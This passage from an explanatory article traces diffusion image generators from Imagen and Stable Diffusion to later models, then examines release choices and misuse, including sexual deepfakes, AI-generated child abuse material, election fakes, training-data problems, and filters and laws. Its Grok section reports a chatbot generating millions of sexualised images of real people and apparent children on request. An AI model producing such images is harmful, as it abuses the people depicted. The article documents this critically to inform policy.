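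Google's Imagen, published in May 2022, encodes the caption with T5-XXL, a language model trained only on text, whose 4.6-billion-parameter encoder stays frozen during training. The encoding goes directly, without a prior like DALL-E 2's, to a 2-billion-parameter model that generates a 64-by-64-pixel image. Two smaller models then enlarge the image to 256 by 256 and 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports that enlarging the text encoder improved both realism and match to the caption far more than enlarging the U-Net did. The larger encoder adds little computation to training, because a frozen encoder can process all the captions in advance.

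The Imagen team also trained versions of the model with CLIP's text encoder. These did as well as the T5-XXL version on COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, but judges preferred the T5-XXL version in all 11 categories of DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts that the team wrote or collected. Simple captions evidently do not show how well a model understands language. This experiment is better evidence for using T5-XXL, a language model, than Imagen's win over DALL-E 2, since those two systems also differ in data and design.

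Imagen needed strong guidance, which pushed pixel estimates outside the range from −1 to 1 and saturated the colours. Clipping estimates of 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0 to that range gives 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0, so the difference between the last two is lost. Imagen used "dynamic thresholding" instead, which sets a limit s based on the largest values in the current estimate, clips to the range from −s to s, and divides by s. With s = 2, the three pixels become 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0.

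On COCO, judges rated Imagen's images about as highly as the real photographs for how well they matched the caption, at 91.4 against 91.9 out of 100. Asked to choose the more realistic image, they picked Imagen's over the real photograph about 39% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell them apart. The figure rose to about 44% when Saharia and colleagues left out captions that mention people.

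### Latent diffusion: compressing first

DDPM had spent more than half of its code length on details too small to see. Rombach and colleagues concluded that a cheaper network should remove such details before diffusion begins. Their method has four stages:

1. Train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers and a decoder that rebuilds the image from them. Pixel error alone would give blurry results, so the training also compares images by the features of a pretrained network and adds a GAN-style second network that tries to tell rebuilt patches from real ones. A weak penalty keeps the codes from growing arbitrarily large.
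2. Freeze the autoencoder, encode the training images, and train a denoiser on the codes exactly as DDPM does on pixels.
3. Bring in the text by cross-attention, described below.
4. To generate, start from a grid of noise, run all the sampling steps on that grid, and pass the result through the decoder once.

In cross-attention, each position in the denoiser's grid produces a query vector Q, and each token of the caption, roughly a word, produces a key K and a value V. The layer computes

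softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Suppose that a position's scaled scores against three words are 2, 0 and 0. The softmax gives the first word 79% of the weight and the others 11% each, and the position receives the average of the words' values with those weights. The position where the cube will appear can thus attend mostly to "red" and "cube". The same layers accept any other input that an encoder can turn into a sequence, such as a list of labelled boxes.

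The main design question is how far to compress. Rombach and colleagues trained class-conditional models on ImageNet at 256 pixels with six compression factors. A factor of 8 makes the grid 8 times smaller on each side. Every model had about 390 million parameters and trained for 2 million steps on one A100. Reconstruction FID compares real images with the same images after encoding and decoding. The table gives it for autoencoders that limit the codes to a fixed vocabulary.

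| Factor | Grid | Reconstruction FID | Batch size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pixels) | 256 × 256 | none | 7 | Slow progress |
| 2 | 128 × 128 | 0.16 | 9 | Slow progress |
| 4 | 64 × 64 | 0.58 | 40 | Good |
| 8 | 32 × 32 | 1.14 | 64 | Good |
| 16 | 16 × 16 | 5.15 | 112 | Good |
| 32 | 8 × 8 | 31.83 | 112 | Stalls early |

Too little compression leaves the denoiser modeling invisible detail, while too much discards detail that no denoiser can restore. After 2 million steps, the model with a downsampling factor of 8 had an FID 38 points lower than the pixel model, but its batches were nine times as large, so it had processed nine times as many images. The gap shows the benefit of compression on the same hardware, and it would be smaller if the pixel model had processed as many images.

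Without guidance, latent diffusion and Dhariwal and Nichol's ADM produced images of about equal quality on ImageNet, with FIDs of 10.56 and 10.94. Training ADM took 916 days of V100 time, against 271 for the latent model and 29 for its autoencoder. With guidance, latent diffusion reached 3.60 and ADM 4.59, though they used different kinds of guidance. ADM did better on bedroom images, 1.90 to 2.95, after about four times as much training. For filling in missing parts of images, compression made training and sampling at least 2.7 times as fast. Rombach and colleagues warn that the autoencoder can become a bottleneck where exact pixels matter.

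The text-to-image model in "High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models" has 1.45 billion parameters and nearly equalled GLIDE on COCO. It processed about 265 million images in training (steps multiplied by batch size), compared with 5.1 billion for GLIDE's first model. The next table compares the four systems. None of them trained on COCO, and all the scores are for 256×256-pixel images.

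| System | Source of the text information | Grid of the first image model | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | Transformer trained with the denoiser | 64 × 64 pixels | 12.24 |
| Latent diffusion | Transformer trained with the denoiser | 32 × 32 codes | 12.63 |
| DALL-E 2 | CLIP embedding from a prior | 64 × 64 pixels | 10.39 |
| Imagen | Frozen language model | 64 × 64 pixels | 7.27 |

### Stable Diffusion

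Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model that processed about nine times as many images in training as the 2021 text-to-image model. Its developers were Robin Rombach, of the CompVis group at LMU Munich, and Patrick Esser, who had moved to the video software company Runway. The London startup Stability AI paid for the computing. The model's autoencoder shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 8 and outputs four channels. An image of 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values becomes a grid of 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 values, 48 times fewer. The grid has 64 times fewer positions than the image, so attention between all pairs of positions takes about 4,100 times less computation.

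The denoiser is a U-Net with 860 million parameters, according to the project's documentation on Hugging Face. Following Imagen, the developers used a frozen text encoder, but they chose CLIP's, which is much smaller than T5-XXL. The denoiser reads CLIP's output for every token, not a single summary vector as in DALL-E 2. Even so, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* lists legible text and prompts such as "A red cube on top of a blue sphere" among the things the model handles badly. Compressing a caption into one vector is therefore not the only cause of the trouble with colours.

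CompVis trained version 1.4 in stages, all on subsets of the LAION image collection:

- 237,000 steps at 256 pixels on images with English captions
- 194,000 steps at 512 pixels on high-resolution images
- 515,000 steps at 512 pixels on images that a separate model rated as attractive and probably free of watermarks
- 225,000 steps on a further selection of attractive images, with 10% of the captions hidden so that classifier-free guidance would work

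Stable Diffusion's training used 2,048 images per step and processed 2.4 billion images in total, including many repeats. The model card lists 150,000 hours of A100 time, or about 24 days on 256 GPUs. The training cost about $600,000.

### What training has cost

DDPM's CIFAR-10 model trained in 10.6 hours on a TPU v3-8, equivalent to about 3.5 V100-days. Dhariwal and Nichol's guided ImageNet model took 962 V100-days, and latent diffusion reduced this to 300. Rombach and colleagues count one A100 as 2.2 V100s. By that conversion, Stable Diffusion took about 13,750 V100-days, nearly 4,000 times as much as DDPM's small model two years earlier.

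To compare models trained on different hardware, researchers count floating-point operations (FLOP). An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion per second in 16-bit arithmetic, but real training achieves only part of that. If we assume 30% for Stable Diffusion, the total is

150,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10²² FLOP

With 10% utilisation it would be 1.7 × 10²². The other figures in this table are estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

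| Model | Output | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DDPM, bedrooms (2020) | Images | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| DiT-XL/2 (2022) | Images | 6.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Stable Diffusion 1 (2022) | Images | about 5 × 10²², at 30% utilisation |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | Images | 5.0 × 10²² |
| Movie Gen Video (2024) | Video | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Sora, Veo 2, Veo 3 (2024–2025) | Video | probably above 10²⁵ |

The equal figures for the two versions of Stable Diffusion are suspicious, because version 3 reportedly cost around $10 million, nearly 17 times as much as the first version. Either the first version was trained at well below 30% utilisation, or the $10 million covers much more than the final training run.

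The figures for the largest video models are also uncertain. OpenAI and Google have not published the training computation of Sora or Veo, so Epoch AI infers it from the quality of their videos and the companies' computing resources, and labels the result speculative. Its analysis uses Meta's Movie Gen as a benchmark and puts that model slightly below 10²⁵ FLOP, six times the figure in Epoch AI's own table. In mid-2025 Epoch AI found no image model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Dedicated image models have continued to use far less training computation than language models. Epoch AI's estimate for the language model Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is 10,000 times its estimate for Stable Diffusion 3. Epoch AI observes that standalone vision models never caught up after 2020, and that the largest models began to combine images with text instead.

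Meanwhile, training a model of a given quality has become much cheaper. In 2023, MosaicML trained its own version of Stable Diffusion 2 for less than $50,000. Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PixArt-α*, reached a COCO FID of 7.32, close to Imagen's, for about $28,400. Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *Stretching Each Dollar*, trained a 1.16-billion-parameter model for $1,890 by hiding up to 75% of each image from the main network during training. Its FID was 12.7, about the same as GLIDE's.

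The prices of the cheap runs exclude the autoencoders and text encoders they reuse, which others paid to train, and *Stretching Each Dollar* also used synthetic images from earlier generators. Chen and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's 150,000 hours at $320,000, little more than half of the reported bill, because they assume cheaper hardware rental. COCO scores are also a poor guide to how a model handles difficult prompts, as the comparison of CLIP with T5-XXL showed. It seems safe to say that the cost fell at least tenfold in two years, but the $600,000 and $1,890 figures are not comparable enough for the ratio between them, more than 300, to be a reliable measure of the fall.

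### Transformers, video and hybrid models

Most of the large models since 2024 have replaced the U-Net with a transformer. DiT, which William Peebles and Saining Xie proposed in 2022, cuts the compressed image into square patches, treats each patch as a token, and processes the sequence with standard transformer layers. They trained twelve versions for 400,000 steps each and found a correlation of −0.93 between FID and the computation in one forward pass. Parameter count mattered less. A 33-million-parameter model with small patches and a 130-million-parameter model with larger ones needed similar computation per pass, and both had an FID of 68.4. With the largest network, cutting the patch width from 8 to 2 lowered FID from 106 to 19.5 with almost no change in the number of parameters.

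*Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (Liang et al., 2024) found that training loss falls as a power law in computation between 10¹⁷ and 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Developers can use such a curve to predict the loss of a large training run from small ones. But training Stable Diffusion 3 took almost 10,000 times as much computation as the top of that range, so predictions at that scale require a long extrapolation.

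Stable Diffusion 3 combines a transformer with flow matching and still works on compressed images. FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter model from a company that Rombach, Esser and Blattmann founded, has the same basic design.

Video models extend the compressed grid through time. A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second has 240 frames, so it contains far more data than a single image even after an autoencoder compresses it in time as well as space. OpenAI has described Sora as a diffusion transformer that works on patches of compressed video, and Google has described Veo 3 as a latent diffusion model that generates sound and video together. Meta's Movie Gen uses flow matching and a 30-billion-parameter transformer. The three companies have disclosed their systems' basic methods, but not always their size or training computation.

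Less is known about the image generators inside general-purpose chatbots. In March 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT an image generator built into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI described the generator in its system card as autoregressive, unlike DALL-E, but did not explain how the model's output becomes pixels. A sample image in the announcement showed a whiteboard with a sequence running from tokens through a transformer and then diffusion to pixels. *GPT-ImgEval* (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish images made by diffusion decoders from those made by autoregressive ones, and it classified GPT-4o's images as diffusion-made. This evidence suggests, but does not confirm, that GPT-4o combines the two methods.

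Google introduced Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in August 2025 as "natively multimodal", meaning that one model handles both text and images, but this doesn't specify whether diffusion produces the pixels. Google has described Imagen 3, a separate model, as a latent diffusion model. The Chinese company Tencent has published the design and weights of a hybrid, HunyuanImage 3.0, in which one 80-billion-parameter model predicts text token by token and generates images by diffusion. Experiments with the original Imagen had shown that a stronger language model improves the images more than a larger denoiser does, and a hybrid goes further by using the language model as the denoiser.

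## Releasing image generators: access, training data and misuse

Between April and August 2022, the developers of three text-to-image systems made different decisions about who could use them.

| System | Access in 2022 | Safeguards | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Google published a paper in May, but no model, code or public demo | None needed, since outsiders had no access | Risk of misuse, and web training data that contained pornography, slurs and stereotypes |
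| DALL-E 2 | A small group from April, a million people from the waiting list from July, anyone from September | Filtered training data, blocked prompts, limits on images of real people | Learning from real use while OpenAI could still correct mistakes |
| Stable Diffusion | Anyone could download the weights from 22 August | A licence that forbids harmful uses, and an output filter that users could switch off | Wide access, and control by users |

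OpenAI and Google kept their models on their own servers, so they could refuse a request, suspend a user or tighten a filter after something went wrong. Stability AI gave up that control when it released Stable Diffusion for download, because every downloaded copy runs without the company's involvement.

Outsiders have learned much of what they know about large diffusion models by experimenting on openly released weights, and the cheap training runs of 2023 and 2024 reused published autoencoders and text encoders. Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive, also argued for open release on the grounds that a few companies should not control the technology. The main argument against it is that users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the weights. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) point out in *Deepfakes on Demand* that filters often fail once a model runs on the user's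 own computer.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes weighing these arguments by marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and older software. The assessment takes one threat at a time and excludes harm that existing defences would stop, so the result can differ between, say, election fakes and sexual images.

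### Sexual deepfakes of real people

Fake sexual images are older than diffusion models. In late 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos in which he had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. DeepNude, an app that used a GAN to turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, appeared the same year. Face-swapping alters existing footage, but a text-to-image diffusion model can place a person in a new scene.

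Open weights also allow people to train a model further until it reliably depicts one individual. Hawkins and colleagues, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the records of every such variant tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader on Civitai, a site where users share image models. By December 2024 there were 34,439, which had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded them, and one account had uploaded 975. Some of the people depicted were not well known, including one with fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

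The team then hand-labelled 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people, including 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. Women made up 96% of the people depicted. Uploads to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month of Flux's release, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a better model that was cheap to adapt increased the supply. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but it is not enough to separate the effect of Flux from Civitai's own growth.

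The study counted model variants rather than the images made with them. For ethical reasons, the team generated no images and judged each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the "Celebrity" variants "sexy" and fewer than 1% "nude" or "nsfw". These tags probably understate sexual use, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be discreet. One download might lead to no images or to thousands, and private groups also share variants that the study could not see. The study is therefore good evidence of how easy these tools are to find and whom they target, but it does not estimate the number of victims.

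Model variants made to depict real people provide the strongest case against open-weight release on the test of marginal risk. Face-swapping software already existed, but these variants depend on weights that people can download and retrain. They are also hard to withdraw. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, and two months later the news site 404 Media found that users had moved about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

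### The Grok episode

Closed services can also cause harm on a large scale. In late December 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI added an image-editing feature to its chatbot Grok on the social network X. According to an AFP report on SpaceDaily, users could alter pictures of real people with simple text requests, including to undress them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children.

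The estimate comes from a sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, and that CCDH applied that share to a total of 4.6 million. Red Hot Cyber reports that an OpenAI model sorted the images and that people checked every image of a child. If the sample was random, chance could shift the 65% by less than one percentage point, so errors by the sorting model matter more. The figure for children is less certain because it corresponds to only about 100 images in the sample, and chance could move it by about 20% in either direction.

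CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its estimate of three million sexualised images combines altered photographs of real people with pictures of people who do not exist, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes. The number of deepfakes among them is unknown.

Grok's generator may not have been a diffusion model. When xAI introduced its image model Aurora in December 2024, it described an autoregressive network trained on mixed text and image data. The design of the system that edited pictures a year later is less clear, and it could have combined autoregression and diffusion, as GPT-4o seems to. Either way, the episode shows that a popular service with weak safeguards can enable large-scale abuse even if its weights are not open.

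xAI was able to change its service. On 9 January it limited the editing of existing images to paying users, which Engadget criticized for leaving the problem in place for anyone who paid. Five days later X restricted Grok's ability to undress real people in images. Stability AI has no comparable way to change the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have already downloaded.

### Child sexual abuse material

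The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, publishes the most detailed counts of AI-generated material of this kind. The counts cover realistic files that its analysts assessed as criminal.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | not included |

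The 2024 image figure follows from the two-year total of 15,036 files in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2026 figure and compares it with 4,512 images in 2025, slightly fewer than the 4,586 in the table. Comparing it with 2025 alone is misleading because still images had fallen by about a third that year. There were nearly as many images in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2024, which is still a steep rise.

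The number of images fell as the number of videos jumped. The IWF's analysts think some offenders moved from images to video as open video models became available in 2025, although the charity does not record this systematically. In earlier years the convincing videos were mostly deepfakes and face-swaps, while the new ones are generated from text prompts and still pictures. This is the best indication of what newer generators added, but it is based on analysts' observations, not on tests of which model produced each file.

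The counts also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports, so they don't measure how much material exists. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of reports containing AI material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, while the number of files rose by about 15%. The two can grow at different rates because a single report can contain many files.

AI videos still made up only about 5% of criminal videos in 2025 (3,443 of 63,682), according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. However, 65% of the AI videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the others. Many depict real victims. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) reports that offenders can adapt models with photographs of actual abuse, so that survivors become victims again.

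Children are also reporting suspected fakes of themselves. A British service that helps them block intimate images received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may not have involved AI, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*.

### Political deception

In the 2020 DDPM paper, Ho and colleagues warned that people could use generative models to make fake images and videos of prominent figures for political purposes. They noted that people had long made such fakes by hand, but that models like theirs would make it easier. They did not mention sexual images, for which the evidence of harm is now much stronger than for political fakes.

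*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the broadest review of political cases. It covers every case in WIRED magazine's collection of known AI uses in elections around the world in 2024. For each one, the reviewers identified what AI was used for and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. Schneier reports in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* that half of the uses were not deceptive, and that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI.

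This is in effect a test of marginal risk, and it suggests that AI added little. But the collection includes only cases that somebody noticed, and the cost of making a fake does not show how many voters believed it. Even if AI saves little on each fake, the total savings may be large for someone making thousands of them.

Other evidence is mostly consistent with this. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. In an experiment with more than 5,000 Americans, the political scientists Barari, Lucas and Munger found that a deepfake video of a politician deceived people no more often than the same false story in text or audio. PolitiFact reported in December 2024 that AI had not driven the false claims about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, two of the largest falsehoods before the US election.

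The best-known fake of that campaign was a phone call imitating Joe Biden's voice, which took 20 minutes and cost one dollar to make. Because it was audio, it isn't evidence about image generators. One researcher told PolitiFact that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility, which counting deceived voters would not measure. These studies also predate the video generators of 2026, so they don't rule out a larger effect in later elections.

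### What the training data contained

Stable Diffusion was trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a list of web links and captions for 5.85 billion images. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included 3,226 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. He compared the images with databases of known abuse material and used classifiers to find more. Outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of the cases. Thiel could not show how much these images had affected any model's output.

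LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, took it offline. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which removed 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups. The cleaning removed only what those groups had identified. It helps developers who train new models, but it does not change models already in circulation.

Diffusion models mostly produce new images, but Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) that Stable Diffusion had stored some of its training images. They chose the 350,000 most duplicated images in its training data and generated 500 images from each one's caption, 175 million in total. They recovered 94 training images by a strict measure of similarity, and 109 in total after also inspecting results by eye.

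The team recovered fewer than one in 3,000 of the images they tried, even though they had chosen the images most likely to be recovered. Most of the recovered images appeared at least 100 times in the training data, which suggests that removing duplicates would help. But the team also tried 500 unusual images on Imagen and recovered three, each of which appeared only once in its training data. The same approach recovered none from Stable Diffusion.

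Whether a model contains copies was central to *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in the UK. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain, and argued instead that the model itself was an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025, finding that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store Getty's photographs. It did find limited trademark infringement, because some outputs reproduced Getty's watermarks. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty took the copyright question to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The extraction experiment complicates the High Court's reasoning, since a model that can reproduce a photograph must hold information about it, but the experiment showed this for very few pictures.

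In the US the main dispute is whether training on copyrighted images is fair use. A group of artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and others in 2023, and a judge allowed their central copyright claims to proceed in August 2024. Getty has a separate American case against Stability AI. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025 over images of their characters, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. None of these cases had produced a fair use ruling by the end of 2025, and new ones have followed. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a photography company's claim over at least 100,000 car pictures.

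### Filters, labels, detectors and laws

Developers can filter training data to limit what a model can do at release. OpenAI removed explicit images from DALL-E 2's data and trained the small version of GLIDE that it published on data without any people. Filtering offers less protection once people can train the model further, as they have to make the thousands of variants on Civitai.

Some companies also label generated images, either by attaching signed metadata that records how an image was made or by hiding a watermark in the pixels. Labels only work if platforms preserve and display them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a labelled AI video to eight social platforms, and only one told viewers that it was artificial. Users of open models can also leave labels out, so an image without one may still be AI-generated.

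People are poor at spotting fakes. In a 2025 Microsoft study, more than 12,500 people judged about 287,000 images and were right 62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Microsoft's detector scored above 95% on the same kind of task. But detectors often do much worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, published in 2025, tested open-source detectors on fakes that had circulated online, and they scored 45% lower on these images than on older benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts.

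The Internet Watch Foundation reports that even its trained analysts often recognise an abuse image as synthetic only because they know the victim it depicts. Better detection would help investigators tell which children need rescuing and would help counter political deception. It would do much less for victims of sexual deepfakes, who can suffer harm even when every viewer knows the image is fake.

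Recent laws therefore focus on making and sharing such images:

- **United States:** The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request.
- **United Kingdom:** Creating sexual deepfakes of adults without consent became a crime in early 2026, in addition to sharing them. The government has also made it illegal to adapt or distribute AI models for producing child abuse images. Pandey gives the maximum sentence for developing such a model as five years in prison.
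- **European Union:** The AI Act requires generators to mark their output in machine-readable form and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them. These duties were due to start in August 2026, with more time for existing systems under later amendments. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to add a ban on nudification apps.

The American law applies mainly after publication, while the British offence on AI models also covers people who build or supply the tools. Neither can retrieve copies already on private computers. According to the IWF, AI-generated abuse images are still not illegal in every EU member state.

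It is too early to tell whether these laws reduce harm, and enforcement has been slow in the most prominent case. The British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation into X over Grok in January 2026 and was still publishing updates on it in October (Ofcom, 2026). In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).
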